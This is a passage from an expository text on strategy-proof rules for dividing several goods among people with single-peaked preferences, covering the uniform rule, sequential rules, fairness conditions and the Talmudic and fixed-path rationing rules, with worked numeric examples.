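In an election, everyone has the same outcome. The same is effectively true when Ana and Ben divide 10 litres of oil, because giving Ana 4 litres always leaves Ben 6. If Cleo joins them, giving Ana 4 litres leaves 6 that Ben and Cleo could divide in many ways, and Ana doesn't care which. So, unlike a voter in Border and Jordan's model, she no longer has a single favourite outcome.

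A change in Ana's report can therefore leave her own share the same and still change what the others receive. This happens with the oil under the rule that switches the order of Ben and Cleo. That rule is strategy-proof and unanimous but does not divide each good separately, so Border and Jordan's theorem does not extend to three people without a further condition. Chatterji and colleagues also note that the equivalence with shared goods holds only for two people. Adding replacement monotonicity excludes the switching rule, because it requires the division of the oil to stay the same whenever a change in Ana's report leaves her share of it the same.

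Chatterji and Zeng (2023), in *Decomposability and Strategy-proofness in Multidimensional Models*, study which preferences make this kind of separation possible for shared goods. In their model, each dimension has finitely many options and voters are never indifferent. They look for classes of preferences under which every strategy-proof and unanimous rule splits into strategy-proof rules for the separate dimensions, and any strategy-proof rules for the separate dimensions combine into a strategy-proof rule for the whole choice.

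If preferences are not separable, it isn't obvious what a voter's preference over one dimension is. Whether a voter prefers a large park to a small one may depend on which library is built. Chatterji and Zeng fix every other dimension at the voter's favourite option and use the ranking that results.

Chatterji and Zeng illustrate their answer with public facilities, such as a sports complex and a shopping mall, that a region has to place at stations along a railway. People in the countryside prefer stations closer to home. In the city, a metro connects all the stations, so people may rank those stations in any order. Chatterji and Zeng call such preferences hybrid. In each dimension, hybrid preferences are like single-peaked preferences outside a middle section but much less restricted within it. If the middle section contains no options of its own, the preferences are multidimensional single-peaked.

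On sufficiently rich classes of preferences, separate decisions and strategy-proofness are compatible in this sense exactly when the preferences are hybrid. Deciding each dimension separately therefore does not require single-peakedness, at least when everyone shares the outcome. An important step in the proof is showing that the rules depend only on people's favourite options, just as Bonifacio's proof first shows that rules for dividing goods are own-peak-only.

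### Could another strategy-proof rule do better?

Multidimensional sequential rules are same-sided, so they waste nothing when each good is considered alone, but people may still gain by trading one good for another, such as flour for oil.

We can judge how serious this is by comparing whole rules instead of single divisions. A rule $f$ *dominates* a rule $h$ if, at every profile $R$, every agent $i$ likes $f_i(R)$ at least as much as $h_i(R)$. Bonifacio shows that a rule is efficient exactly when no rule that dominates it makes any agent better off at any profile. However, a rule that dominates a strategy-proof rule may reward lying, as the improved version of equal division did.

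Bonifacio therefore compares each strategy-proof, own-peak-only rule only with others of the same type. Such a rule is *Pareto-undominated strategy-proof* if any rule of this type that dominates it is equally good for everyone at every profile. It is *strongly* undominated if no other rule of this type dominates it. The idea comes from Anno and Sasaki, who call it second-best efficiency and do not require the rules to be own-peak-only.

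For strategy-proof, own-peak-only rules, $f$ dominates $h$ exactly when every option set under $f$ contains the corresponding option set under $h$. If Ana has more bundles to choose from under $f$, her best one is at least as good as her best one under $h$. Conversely, suppose $f$ dominates $h$ and Ana can get some bundle $x$ under $h$. If $x$ is her peak, $h$ gives it to her, so $f$ must too, which means her option set under $f$ also contains $x$.

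Suppose there are 10 kilos of flour and 6 litres of oil, and Ben's peak is (7, 2). Ana's option sets under three rules are as follows.

| Rule | Ana's option set |
|---|---|
| Equal division | only (5, 3) |
| Uniform rule with limits of 1 kilo and half a litre | $[4, 5] \times [3, 3.5]$ |
| Uniform rule | $[3, 5] \times [3, 4]$ |

Each set contains the one above it, and the same holds for Ben and for all other reports. The uniform rule therefore dominates the other two, and the rule with limits dominates equal division. The rule with limits belongs to a family that Anno describes.

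For two people, Anno and Sasaki proved that every strategy-proof and same-sided rule is strongly undominated. Bonifacio extended the result to any number of people. Every strategy-proof, unanimous and replacement monotonic rule is strongly undominated among strategy-proof, own-peak-only rules. This result covers every multidimensional sequential rule.

For the proof, let $f$ be one of these rules and suppose that a different strategy-proof, own-peak-only rule $h$ dominates it. Then every option set under $h$ contains the corresponding one under $f$, and at least one is larger. So for some reports by the others, some agent, say Ana, can get a bundle $z$ under $h$ but not under $f$.

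Let $z$ be Ana's peak. She gets $z$ under $h$ and something else under $f$, for example less flour than she wants. Since $f$ is same-sided, flour is then scarce, and nobody gets more flour under $f$ than they want. Ana gets more flour under $h$, so somebody else, say Ben, gets less. Ben gets no more than his ideal amount under $f$, so $h$ leaves him further from it.

Ben may still prefer what he gets under $h$, because he may also get a better amount of oil. But some preference with the same peak gives flour so much weight that he would prefer his bundle under $f$. Both rules are own-peak-only, so he would receive the same two bundles if he had that preference. Therefore, $h$ doesn't dominate $f$. The argument is the same, with the directions reversed, if Ana gets too much flour under $f$.

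With only two people, the last step is unnecessary. Ben gets whatever Ana leaves, so if $h$ gives Ana her peak, Ben's bundle under $h$ is no closer to his peak in any good and is further from it in at least one, which makes him worse off whatever his trade-offs are. The argument therefore also rules out competing rules that use information beyond the peaks, in line with Anno and Sasaki's theorem. For larger groups, Bonifacio's proof does not rule out a strategy-proof rule that uses such information and dominates a sequential one.

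### How much the guarantee is worth

One undominated rule can leave everybody worse off than another at a particular profile. In the earlier example where Ana and Ben both have the peak (8, 8) and weigh flour and oil equally, they do better under the uniform rule than under split priority.

Suppose instead that Ana weights her squared shortfall of flour nine times as heavily as her squared shortfall of oil, and Ben does the reverse. Each then has a loss of 90 under the uniform rule but 36 under split priority. Neither rule dominates the other, and a planner who doesn't know how they weight the two goods cannot tell which rule will suit them better.

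The guarantee also allows unequal rules. Ana's dictatorship over Ben is undominated too, because any rule that is better for Ben at one profile is worse for Ana at some profile. The theorem does imply that if the cooperative uses a sequential rule for each good, it cannot switch to another strategy-proof, own-peak-only rule without making someone worse off at some profile.

In *On the operation of multiple matching markets*, Anno and Kurino (2015) reach a similar conclusion for markets that match people with places or objects. If each market separately uses a strategy-proof and non-wasteful rule, the combined rule is strategy-proof and no other strategy-proof rule dominates it. They see this as support for the common practice of running such markets independently. Here too, the comparison is only with strategy-proof rules, so people might still gain from trading a place in one market for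 a place in another.

Like other peaks-only rules, a multidimensional sequential rule always gives the same division when everyone always wants more of everything. It gives each good's reference division for scarcity. If people always want more flour but have an ideal amount of oil, the rule divides the flour in a fixed way, and only the division of the oil depends on their reports.

Fixed-price trading can do better than the uniform rule for people who always want more. In the earlier example with Cobb–Douglas preferences, it left both Ana and Ben better off than the half of each good that the uniform rule would have given them.

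This does not contradict the theorem, because fixed-price trading can be worse when people have ideal amounts. Suppose Ana and Ben each start with 5 kilos and 5 litres, trade one for one, and want to get as close as possible to their peaks, (7, 2) for Ana and (3, 8) for Ben. Ana gives Ben 2.5 litres for 2.5 kilos, which leaves her with (7.5, 2.5) and him with (2.5, 7.5). Any sequential rule would have given both of them their peaks. A planner who knows that people always want more should consider fixed-price trading, but sequential rules are more useful when people have different ideal amounts.

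### Which preferences allow such rules?

All the results so far assume that preferences are multidimensional single-peaked. Chatterji and colleagues instead assume that a rule with certain properties exists and ask what this implies about people's preferences.

Chatterji and colleagues study a model in which each person has an entitlement and the entitlements add up to the supply. They assume that the rule is strategy-proof, peaks-only and same-sided, and that it always gives people something they like at least as much as their entitlement. They also assume that the class of possible preferences is rich enough to include preferences with the same peak but very different trade-offs. They prove that, under these assumptions, everyone's preferences must satisfy two conditions.

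1. If $x$ lies between a person's entitlement and their peak, and $y$ lies between $x$ and the peak, the person likes $y$ at least as much as $x$.
2. If $x$ lies outside the box between the entitlement and the peak, the person likes the closest bundle in the box at least as much as $x$.

Such preferences are called multidimensional single-peaked relative to the entitlement, a weaker condition than ordinary single-peakedness. Suppose Ana is entitled to 4 of 10 kilos of flour and her ideal amount is 7. Between 4 and 7 kilos, she must like a larger amount at least as much as a smaller one, and she must not prefer any amount below 4 to 4 itself. She may rank amounts above 7 in any order, as long as she likes none of them better than 7. For instance, she might prefer 10 kilos to 8 because she could sell a full sack.

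Two cases show why strategy-proofness leads to these conditions. Ben is entitled to the other 6 kilos. In the first case, his ideal amount is 4, so the flour is scarce and same-sidedness allows him at most 4 kilos. He cannot get less, because someone with the same peak who strongly disliked shortages would prefer the entitlement of 6. So he gets 4 and Ana gets 6. If Ana claimed an ideal of 5 instead, there would be too much flour, and by similar reasoning she would get exactly 5. Strategy-proofness means she cannot gain from this lie, so she must like 6 at least as much as 5.

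Now suppose Ben's ideal amount is 8 kilos. Both want more than their entitlements, but neither can get more without pushing the other below theirs, so Ana gets 4 kilos and Ben gets 6. If Ana claimed an ideal of 2, the ideal amounts would add up to 10 and she would get 2. She must therefore like 4 at least as much as 2.

No such argument applies to 8 and 10 kilos. Whenever Ana could get either of them, she could also get 7, so a strategy-proof rule can always be applied without knowing which of the two she prefers.

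These conditions are also sufficient. If everyone's preferences satisfy them, the planner can use a sequential rule for each good that starts from the entitlements and splits corrections equally, as far as the supply allows. Each person's share of each good is between their entitlement and their ideal amount, so by the first condition nobody is worse off than with their entitlement. Chatterji and colleagues show that the rule is also strategy-proof for these preferences. Rules of this kind therefore work for more kinds of preferences than they were originally defined for.

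If the planner wants a method that works for every possible set of entitlements, the first condition applies everywhere, because any bundle could be Ana's entitlement. Her preferences must then be multidimensional single-peaked in the ordinary sense, except that some ties are possible.

Two of the assumptions about the rule are clearly necessary: that it is same-sided, and that it leaves no one worse off than with their entitlement. A rule that always gives people their entitlements is strategy-proof for any preferences, but it is not same-sided. With two people and one good, a dictatorship is also strategy-proof for any preferences with a single best amount, but it can leave the other person worse off than with their entitlement. It is less clear whether the peaks-only assumption is necessary. Bonifacio could derive it from other properties because the class of preferences was known from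 the start. Here the class is not known in advance, and Chatterji and colleagues could neither do without the assumption nor find an example in which the theorem fails without it.

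## Equal treatment and the uniform rule

The multidimensional sequential rules include both dictatorship and the uniform rule. One way to choose among them is to require equal treatment. Although this condition applies only when two agents report the same preference, adding it to the earlier conditions leaves only the uniform rule.

### Computing the rule

For several goods, the uniform rule applies the one-good formula to each good separately, so each good has its own limit.

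Suppose the cooperative has 12 kilos of flour and 15 litres of oil.

| | Peak | Bundle received |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | (2, 2) | (2, 4) |
| Ben | (4, 7) | (4, 7) |
| Cleo | (8, 4) | (6, 4) |

The three want 14 kilos of flour in total but only 12 are available, so the limit is a maximum. A limit of 6 kilos reduces only Cleo's share, and the shares are 2, 4 and 6. They want only 13 of the 15 litres of oil, so the limit for oil is a minimum. A minimum of 4 litres gives Ana 2 litres more than she wants, and the shares are 4, 7 and 4.

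No one prefers another person's bundle. Cleo gets less flour than she wants, but nobody gets more than she does. Ana gets more oil than she wants, but nobody gets less than she does. The same is true at every profile, because anyone who gets less of a good than they want has the largest share of it, and anyone who gets more than they want has the smallest. Each person's bundle therefore lies between their peak and any different bundle that someone else receives.

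Everyone also likes their bundle at least as much as an equal share of everything, which is (4, 5) here. Each person's share of each good is either their ideal amount or between that amount and an equal share.

### Waste and joint lies

Earlier examples showed that the uniform rule can be inefficient and can reward joint lies when two people want everything. Both problems can also occur when neither person wants everything. Let the supply be (18, 12), Ana's peak (13.5, 9) and Ben's peak (12, 10.5). Both goods are scarce, and both people want more than half of each, so the rule gives each of them (9, 6).

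Suppose Ana's loss is her squared shortfall of flour plus four times her squared shortfall of oil. Ben's is the same with flour and oil swapped.

| | Ana's bundle | Ben's bundle | Loss of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform rule | (9, 6) | (9, 6) | 56.25 |
| After a trade | (7.5, 7.5) | (10.5, 4.5) | 45 |

Ana and Ben both prefer the second division, and they can reach it by lying together. Ana claims she wants only 7.5 kilos of flour, and Ben claims he wants only 4.5 litres of oil. Both goods remain scarce, so the rule grants these smaller claims and gives the rest of each good to the other person.

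The agreement requires trust, however, because if Ana understates her ideal amount of flour, Ben does better by telling the truth. He then gets (10.5, 6) and Ana is left with (7.5, 6). Under the uniform rule, two people can never gain from a joint lie that neither has a reason to abandon. Suppose Ben sticks to his lie and Ana has no reason to abandon hers. Her option set is a box with a single best bundle for her, so her lie must give her the same bundle as honesty would. By non-bossiness, Ben then gets the same bundle as if he alone had lied, and by strategy-proofness he would do at least as well by being honest. The same argument applies to Ana. So the danger comes from groups that can enforce an agreement, such as members of a family or people who deal with each other every week.

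### The two-person case

With two people, the formula from the previous section gives a short proof that the uniform rule is unique. A strategy-proof and unanimous rule then has only two free numbers for each good: Ana's share $s$ when both people want all of it and her share $e$ when neither wants any.

Suppose both people want everything. The rule uses only their peaks, so the bundles they get don't depend on their trade-offs. If the two bundles differed, one would be better than the other under some preference with this peak, and the rule would violate equal treatment when both people had that preference. The bundles must therefore be identical, so $s$ is half the supply of every good. The same argument with both people wanting nothing shows that $e$ is also half.

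Amorós had proved a version of this result in 2002 under stronger conditions. As Morimoto and colleagues restate it, the uniform rule is the only rule for two people that is strategy-proof, same-sided and envy-free. The result also holds if, instead of being envy-free, the rule must give identical bundles to people with identical preferences.

Anno derived the uniform rule from different conditions in a forerunner of the 2013 paper by Anno and Sasaki. The theorem requires that a rule be own-peak-only, that everyone like their bundle at least as much as an equal share, and that no other strategy-proof rule dominate it and make someone better off at some profile. The theorem does not assume unanimity or same-sidedness.

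Option sets show why these conditions are enough. Suppose Ana and Ben are dividing 10 kilos of flour and 6 litres of oil, and Ben's peak is (7, 2). Whatever Ana chooses from her option set, Ben must like the remainder at least as much as the equal split, (5, 3). This must hold for every preference with his peak, because the rule uses only the peak. The remainder must therefore lie between (7, 2) and (5, 3) for each good, so Ana can get only 3 to 5 kilos of flour and 3 to 4 litres of oil.

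This rectangle is her option set under the uniform rule. Any strategy-proof, own-peak-only rule that guarantees the value of an equal share therefore gives each person no options beyond those she has under the uniform rule, and the uniform rule dominates it. Such a rule must be the uniform rule if no strategy-proof rule improves on it.

For two people, Anno's theorem implies the other theorems. Strategy-proofness and unanimity make a rule own-peak-only and undominated. Equal treatment then guarantees Ana an outcome at least as good for her as half of everything. She could always get half by copying Ben's report, and under a strategy-proof rule, reporting honestly must be at least as good for her as copying him.

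### Larger groups

The theorems for any number of people differ in what they ask for besides strategy-proofness.

| Theorem | People | In place of efficiency | Fairness | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amorós | two | same-sided | envy-free, or identical bundles for identical preferences | none |
| Anno | two | undominated among strategy-proof rules | at least as good as an equal share | own-peak-only |
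| Adachi | any number | same-sided | envy-free | none |
| Morimoto and colleagues | any number | unanimous | equal treatment | non-bossy |
| Bonifacio (2025) | any number | undominated among strategy-proof, own-peak-only rules | equal treatment | replacement monotonic |

Adachi extends Amorós's result to larger groups without any condition on how one person's report affects others, but requires envy-freeness, a demanding fairness condition. Envy-freeness restricts the rule at every profile, while equal treatment applies only when two people report the same preference.

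Morimoto and colleagues weaken both same-sidedness and envy-freeness but add non-bossiness. Neither theorem implies the other. They defend non-bossiness as a form of consistency. If a new member replaces Ana and receives the same bundle, the amounts left for Ben and Cleo are unchanged, so their division should not change either. This is a better argument than an appeal to simplicity. Thomson's market example still applies, though, because the new member's preferences may change how scarce the goods are.

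Bonifacio's theorem requires the rule to be undominated instead of unanimous. Given replacement monotonicity, this is a weaker requirement, since every strategy-proof, unanimous and replacement monotonic rule is undominated. But the theorem also assumes replacement monotonicity, which is stronger than non-bossiness, and covers only own-peak-only rules.

For strategy-proof rules that are unanimous and replacement monotonic, uniqueness follows quickly from the earlier results, which show that such a rule divides each good separately, using only people's ideal amounts of that good. As in the two-person case, people with identical preferences must therefore get identical bundles. If Ana and Ben want the same amount of flour but different amounts of oil, we can make their preferences identical without affecting how the flour is divided. They must then get equal shares of flour, so their shares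 were already equal before the change. Ching's one-good theorem therefore applies to each good. Non-bossiness alone does not establish in advance that the rule divides each good separately, so Morimoto and colleagues need a much longer proof.

### Why equal bundles do not imply equal shares

Equal treatment over whole bundles does not guarantee equal treatment in the division of flour, which Ching's theorem requires. The theorem therefore cannot be applied to flour simply by holding the other goods fixed.

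Morimoto and colleagues use a two-person rule that satisfies equal treatment to illustrate the problem. If Ana and Ben report identical preferences, each gets half of each good. Otherwise, Ana gets her peak and Ben gets the rest.

Suppose there are 12 kilos of flour and 12 litres of oil, Ana's peak is (4, 8) and Ben's is (4, 4). They rank amounts of flour in the same way, but their preferences over bundles differ because they want different amounts of oil. Ana therefore gets (4, 8), which includes her ideal amount of flour, and Ben gets (8, 4), which includes twice his.

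This rule isn't strategy-proof. If Ben weighs the goods equally, he gains by copying Ana's report and getting (6, 6). The rule therefore doesn't contradict the uniqueness theorem, but any proof of the theorem has to use strategy-proofness to get from equal treatment over bundles to equal treatment in flour.

A second difficulty arises even when two people have the same preference. With one good, if their shares are on the same side of their ideal amount and they find the shares equally good, the shares must be equal. With two goods, one person can have more flour and the other more oil, and both can find the two bundles equally good.

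### The proof for any number of people

Morimoto and colleagues begin with profiles at which, for every good except flour, the ideal amounts add up exactly to the supply. As explained earlier, only the flour then remains to be divided, and its division depends only on the peaks.

The proof then uses people who care almost only about flour. For example, if there are 15 litres of oil and errors in flour count 30,000 times as much as errors in oil, no change in oil can make up for getting an amount of flour 0.1 kilos further from their ideal.

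- If a person switches between two such preferences with the same ideal amount of flour, their share of flour changes by less than 0.1 kilos, even if their ideal amount of oil changes greatly. Otherwise, one of the two reports would be a profitable lie.
- If two people have the same preference of this kind, their shares of flour differ by less than 0.1 kilos. Otherwise, one would clearly have the better bundle, which equal treatment forbids.

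Together, these facts give an approximate version of equal treatment for flour alone. To see how the proof uses it, suppose there are 12 kilos of flour and nobody wants any. The uniform rule gives everyone 4 kilos. Suppose some other rule with the four properties gives Ana 5, although the ideal amounts of oil add up to exactly the amount available.

We first replace everyone's preference with one that has the same peak but puts almost all the weight on flour. The division doesn't change, because it depends only on the peaks. We then replace these preferences, one at a time, with a single common preference that also puts almost all the weight on flour but whose peak for flour is zero.

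1. After Ana switches, she still has more than 4.9 kilos. Ben and Cleo share less than 7.1, so one of them, say Ben, has less than 3.6.
2. After Ben switches, he has less than 3.7 kilos. Ana now has the same preference as Ben, so she has less than 3.8. Cleo must therefore have more than 4.5.
3. After Cleo switches, she has more than 4.4 kilos. All three now have the same preference, so Ana and Ben each have more than 4.3. Together they have more than 13 kilos, but there are only 12.

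So the rule must give everyone exactly 4 kilos. During these switches, the ideal amounts of oil may no longer fit, and other people's shares may jump. The argument still holds, because each step involves only the shares of the person who switches and those who already have the common preference.

If people want some flour, but each wants no more than 4 kilos, each still gets 4. Everyone gets at least what they want, and raising someone's ideal amount to no more than their current share does not change the division. Now suppose Cleo wants 6 kilos and Ana and Ben want none. If Cleo got more than 6, she would keep that share after lowering her ideal amount to zero, but she gets only 4 when nobody wants any. She therefore gets exactly 6, and a similar argument shows that Ana and Ben split the other 6 equally. Repeating this for people with large ideal amounts gives the uniform division whenever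 there is too much flour, and the reverse argument applies when there is too little.

The last step extends the result to all profiles by replacing each person's preference with one that has the same ideal amount of flour, but whose ideal amount of every other good is what the rule already gives that person. If the new preferences are chosen as in the proof of same-sidedness, strategy-proofness and non-bossiness keep the whole division unchanged. The ideal amounts of each other good now add up to its supply, so the division of flour is uniform. Since the ideal amounts of flour have not changed, it was also uniform at the original profile. The same argument works for every good.

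### Which conditions are needed

Morimoto and colleagues show that three of their four conditions are independent by giving a rule that fails each one and satisfies the rest.

| Rule | Condition it fails |
|---|---|
| Proportional rule | strategy-proofness |
| Serial dictatorship | equal treatment |
| Equal division | unanimity |

The same three rules served this purpose with one good. A serial dictatorship violates equal treatment with two goods. If the order is Ana, Ben, Cleo, all three have the peak (8, 4), and the supply is (12, 15), then Ana gets her peak, Ben gets (4, 4), and Cleo gets (0, 7).

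No comparable example is known for non-bossiness, so whether the theorem holds without it is unresolved. Many bossy rules, including some sequential dictatorships, are strategy-proof and unanimous. But those rules favour whoever chooses first, and Morimoto and colleagues found it too complicated to construct a bossy rule that also satisfies equal treatment. By Adachi's theorem, such a rule would violate same-sidedness or envy-freeness at some profile.

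It is unknown whether Bonifacio's theorem still holds if non-bossiness replaces replacement monotonicity. Equivalently, it is unknown whether Morimoto and colleagues' theorem still holds if the rule must be undominated and own-peak-only instead of unanimous.

A third possibility is to replace non-bossiness with Serizawa's condition on joint lies by two people that neither has a reason to abandon. With one good, only the uniform rule satisfies this condition, unanimity and equal treatment. By the argument above, the uniform rule also meets Serizawa's condition with several goods, but it is not known whether any other rule then satisfies all three.

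Anno's theorem does not hold without the assumption that the rule is own-peak-only. The odd rule that usually splits everything equally, but sometimes gives Ana the whole supply, guarantees each person at least the value of an equal share. Some undominated strategy-proof rule is at least as good as the odd rule for both people at every profile. This undominated rule cannot be the uniform rule, because at some profiles both people strictly prefer the odd rule's division to the uniform one. Undominated rules that use information beyond the peaks can therefore also guarantee each person the value of an equal share.

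### Narrower and wider classes of preferences

Morimoto and colleagues prove their theorem for continuous, strictly convex and separable preferences, then extend it to all continuous and strictly convex preferences that are multidimensional single-peaked. The theorem may fail for smaller classes of preferences, because people then have fewer ways to lie. For example, a planner might know that everyone dislikes getting a kilo too much exactly as much as getting a kilo too little. With one good, the uniform rule is still the only strategy-proof and same-sided rule that satisfies equal treatment for such symmetric preferences. Whether this holds for several goods is an open question, because the proof relies on asymmetric preferences.

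Cho and Thomson proved the impossibility for linear preferences. They also studied how far the class of preferences can be widened when the uniform rule is extended to several goods. One can show directly where the uniform rule itself stops being strategy-proof.

Suppose a baker wants 2 kilos of flour for every litre of oil and has the peak (8, 4). The supply is (10, 4), and the other person's peak is (2, 4). The uniform rule gives the baker (8, 2), but with 2 litres of oil, the baker wants only 4 kilos of flour. By claiming a peak of 4 kilos of flour, the baker gets (5, 2), which the baker prefers.

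The uniform rule can also fail to be strategy-proof when the goods don't interact. In an earlier example with 10 kilos of flour, Ana's ideal amount was 7 kilos, and it caused no problem if she preferred 10 kilos to 8. But if there are 20 kilos and Ben wants 12, the rule gives her 8 if she tells the truth and 10 if she claims to want 10, so she gains by lying.

A planner who must use the uniform rule for any supply and any number of people cannot avoid such cases. If a bundle $x$ lies between Ana's peak and another bundle $y$, the supply could make $y$ an equal share, while the others' reports let Ana get anything between $y$ and $x$. The rule would then give her $x$, and she would have a reason to lie unless she liked $x$ at least as much as $y$. (If $y$ contains none of some good, nearby bundles and continuity give the same conclusion.) Apart from allowing ties, this condition defines multidimensional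 single-peaked preferences, so the class cannot be widened further without giving someone a reason to lie.

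## Changes in supply, and indivisible objects

The rules so far divide a fixed supply among a fixed group. In a real cooperative, deliveries vary in size and members come and go. We now consider rules that cover every supply and every group, and write $f(R, \Omega)$ for the division of the supply $\Omega$ among the people whose preferences are listed in $R$. We can then ask how a rule's divisions for different supplies and groups should be related.

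### Linking one situation to another

A rule is *resource monotonic* if no agent receives less of any good when the supply grows. In symbols, if $\Omega'_\ell \ge \Omega_\ell$ for every good $\ell$, then $f_{i\ell}(R, \Omega') \ge f_{i\ell}(R, \Omega)$ for every agent $i$ and every good $\ell$.

A rule is *consistent* if any subgroup that pools what it received and divides the total again by the same rule reaches the same division. For every subgroup $S$ and every agent $i$ in $S$,

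$$f_i\Big(R_S,\ \sum_{j \in S} f_j(R, \Omega)\Big) = f_i(R, \Omega).$$

For example, if Ana, Ben and Cleo want 2, 5 and 8 hours of shop work and only 12 hours are available, the uniform rule gives them 2, 5 and 5. If Ana leaves with her 2 hours, the rule still gives Ben and Cleo 5 each of the remaining 10. Erlanson and Szwagrzak trace the idea to John Harsanyi, who argued in 1959 that if two people pool their shares of a good compromise and divide them again, they should not arrive at a different compromise.

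**Every consistent rule is non-bossy.** Suppose Ana changes her report but her bundle stays the same. The others then share the same total as before, and their reports haven't changed. By consistency, they get the bundles the rule would give them if they divided that total without Ana, so their bundles stay the same too.

Consistency and resource monotonicity together also imply replacement monotonicity. Suppose Ana's new report gives her a kilo more flour and 2 litres less oil. The others then have a kilo less flour and 2 litres more oil to divide, and we can make this change in two steps.

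1. Add the 2 litres of oil. Nobody's share of either good falls, and since the others' total amount of flour is the same, each of them keeps the same amount of flour.
2. Take away the kilo of flour. Nobody's share of either good rises, and each person's amount of oil stays the same.

So nobody else ends up with more flour or less oil, as replacement monotonicity requires. It follows that if anyone could take the whole supply, a strategy-proof, unanimous, consistent and resource monotonic rule is a multidimensional sequential rule for any one group and supply.

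### Dividing by maximising a sum

Erlanson and Szwagrzak found a compact description of all the rules with these four properties. For each good, the planner chooses two functions for each person, $u_{i\ell}$ for scarcity and $v_{i\ell}$ for excess. The functions are continuous and strictly concave, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. If good $\ell$ is scarce, the rule chooses the shares $z_i$ that solve

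$$\max \sum_i u_{i\ell}(z_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i z_i = \Omega_\ell \ \text{ and } \ z_i \le p_\ell(R_i) \text{ for every } i.$$

If there is too much of the good, the rule uses the functions $v_{i\ell}$ and requires $z_i \ge p_\ell(R_i)$ instead. Erlanson and Szwagrzak call such a rule separably concave. **For divisible goods, a rule is strategy-proof, unanimous, consistent and resource monotonic exactly when it is separably concave.** The result first appeared in their 2014 working paper, later published as *Strategy-proof assignment of multiple resources* (Erlanson and Flores-Szwagrzak, 2015).

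The functions are part of the rule and need not describe anyone's preferences. People report only their preferences, and the rule uses only the peaks of those preferences, which limit the shares.

The simplest choice is $-z^2$ for everyone. With 12 hours of work and ideal amounts of 2, 5 and 8, the rule minimizes the sum of squares.

| Division | Within the ideal amounts? | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
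| (4, 4, 4) | no, Ana wants only 2 | 48 |
| (2, 5, 5) | yes | 54 |
| (2, 4, 6) | yes | 56 |
| (1, 4, 7) | yes | 66 |

Moving an hour from a person with many hours to a person with few lowers the sum of squares, so the rule equalises the shares as far as the ideal amounts allow, which gives the uniform division.

As under the sequential rules, a person who gets less work than they want cannot get more by changing their claim, and a person who gets too much cannot get less. This holds for any strictly concave functions.

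Consistency also holds. If Ben and Cleo could get a larger sum by dividing their 10 hours differently, making the same change to the original division would raise the total for all three.

### Priorities, claims and the Talmud

Other functions give unequal rules. Suppose Ana's function is $-z^2$ and Ben's and Cleo's are $-2z^2$. At the maximum, an extra hour adds the same amount for everyone who is short of work, so Ana gets twice as many hours as each of the others. If all three want 12 hours, the division is (6, 3, 3).

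To give Ana strict priority, the planner can choose functions under which an extra hour always adds more for her than for anyone else. With the functions $100z - z^2$ for Ana, $50z - z^2$ for Ben and $-z^2$ for Cleo, and at most 12 hours to divide, an extra hour adds at least 76 for Ana, between 26 and 50 for Ben, and nothing or less for Cleo. Ana therefore gets her ideal amount first, then Ben. If they want 6, 5 and 8 hours and there are 12 to divide, they get 6, 5 and 1. When there are more hours than the three want in total, reversing the order of the functions gives the unwanted hours to Cleo first. The resulting rule is a serial dictatorship.

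If people start with entitlements $\omega_i$ that add up to the supply, the planner can use $-(z - \omega_i)^2$. Everyone then likes their bundle at least as much as their entitlement. Nobody would prefer to adjust their entitlement by another person's adjustment instead of their own, a condition that David Schmeidler and Karl Vind called fair net trades.

A much older example comes from the Babylonian Talmud, which lists divisions for some cases in which people's claims add up to more than there is. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler found a general procedure behind these divisions in 1985, and Peyton Young showed in 1987 that it maximises a sum. If $c_i$ is person $i$'s claim, the function is

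$$u_i(z) = \begin{cases} \ln z & \text{if } z \le c_i/2, \\ \ln(c_i - z) & \text{if } z \ge c_i/2. \end{cases}$$

(The logarithm is infinite at zero, which the definition above does not allow, but finite functions can give the same divisions.)

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo can work at most 4, 8 and 12 hours, and each wants as much work as possible. These maximum hours replace the claims.

| Hours available | Talmudic division | Division with $-z^2$ |
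|---|---|---|
| 6 | (2, 2, 2) | (2, 2, 2) |
| 12 | (2, 4, 6) | (4, 4, 4) |
| 18 | (2, 6, 10) | (4, 7, 7) |

The Talmudic division equalises what people get until each reaches half of their claim. Beyond that, it equalises what they still lack, so with 18 hours each person is 2 hours short of their claim. A person's ideal amount can also be less than their maximum hours. If there are 12 hours and Ben wants only 3, he gets 3 and Cleo gets 7.

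The planner has to know the claims independently of what people report. If Ana could report her own maximum, she could raise her share of the 12 hours from 2 to 4 by reporting 8 hours instead of 4. The rule is strategy-proof only because a false report can change her stated ideal amount but not the function the planner has chosen for her.

Erlanson and Szwagrzak's theorem also covers goods that come in whole units, such as one-hour shifts, but the functions must produce whole-number allocations. The function $-z^2$ doesn't, because it would split a single shift between Ana and Ben. The planner can instead give each person a decreasing list of numbers, with no number repeated across lists, and assign each shift to the person with the highest unused number. If Ana's list is 10, 8, 6 and Ben's is 9, 7, 5, and each wants all 3 available shifts, Ana gets 2 and Ben gets 1. Exactly equal treatment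 is impossible here because 3 whole shifts can't be divided evenly between two people.

### Fixed paths

For a single good, these rules were already known in another form. *Rationing a Commodity Along Fixed Paths* (Moulin, 1998; journal version 1999) describes a path along which everyone's share grows with the supply. Anyone who wants less than their share on the path gets their ideal amount, and the others move further along the path until they have used up the supply. A separate path applies when the supply exceeds what people want. Moulin proved that the fixed-path rules are exactly the strategy-proof, efficient, consistent and resource monotonic rules, both for divisible goods and for whole units.

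A path and a set of functions contain the same information. Suppose the path always gives Ana half the total and Ben and Cleo a quarter each. Ana then reaches $z$ hours when the total is $2z$, and Ben when it is $4z$. If the value of an extra hour is the negative of these totals, we get the same functions as above, $-z^2$ for Ana and $-2z^2$ for Ben.

Erlanson and Szwagrzak also strengthen Moulin's theorem by replacing efficiency with unanimity. Suppose a rule divides work inefficiently, so that Ben has 3 hours and wants 5, while Cleo has 4 and wants 3. By consistency, they would get the same shares if the rule divided their 7 hours between just the two of them. Ben could then claim to want 4 hours. Since $4 + 3 = 7$, unanimity would give him 4, which he prefers to 3, so the rule would not be strategy-proof.

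*On Fixed-Path Rationing Methods* (Ehlers, 2001) gives a short proof of Moulin's theorem. It first shows that the rule follows a path when there are only two people, then extends this to larger groups. The extension works because two consistent and resource monotonic rules that agree for every pair of people must agree for every group. If they disagreed for some group, one rule would give, say, Ana more and Ben less than the other. By consistency, the same two-person rule would produce both divisions between Ana and Ben, from different totals. But by resource monotonicity, neither of them can get less from the larger total, so the disagreement is impossible.

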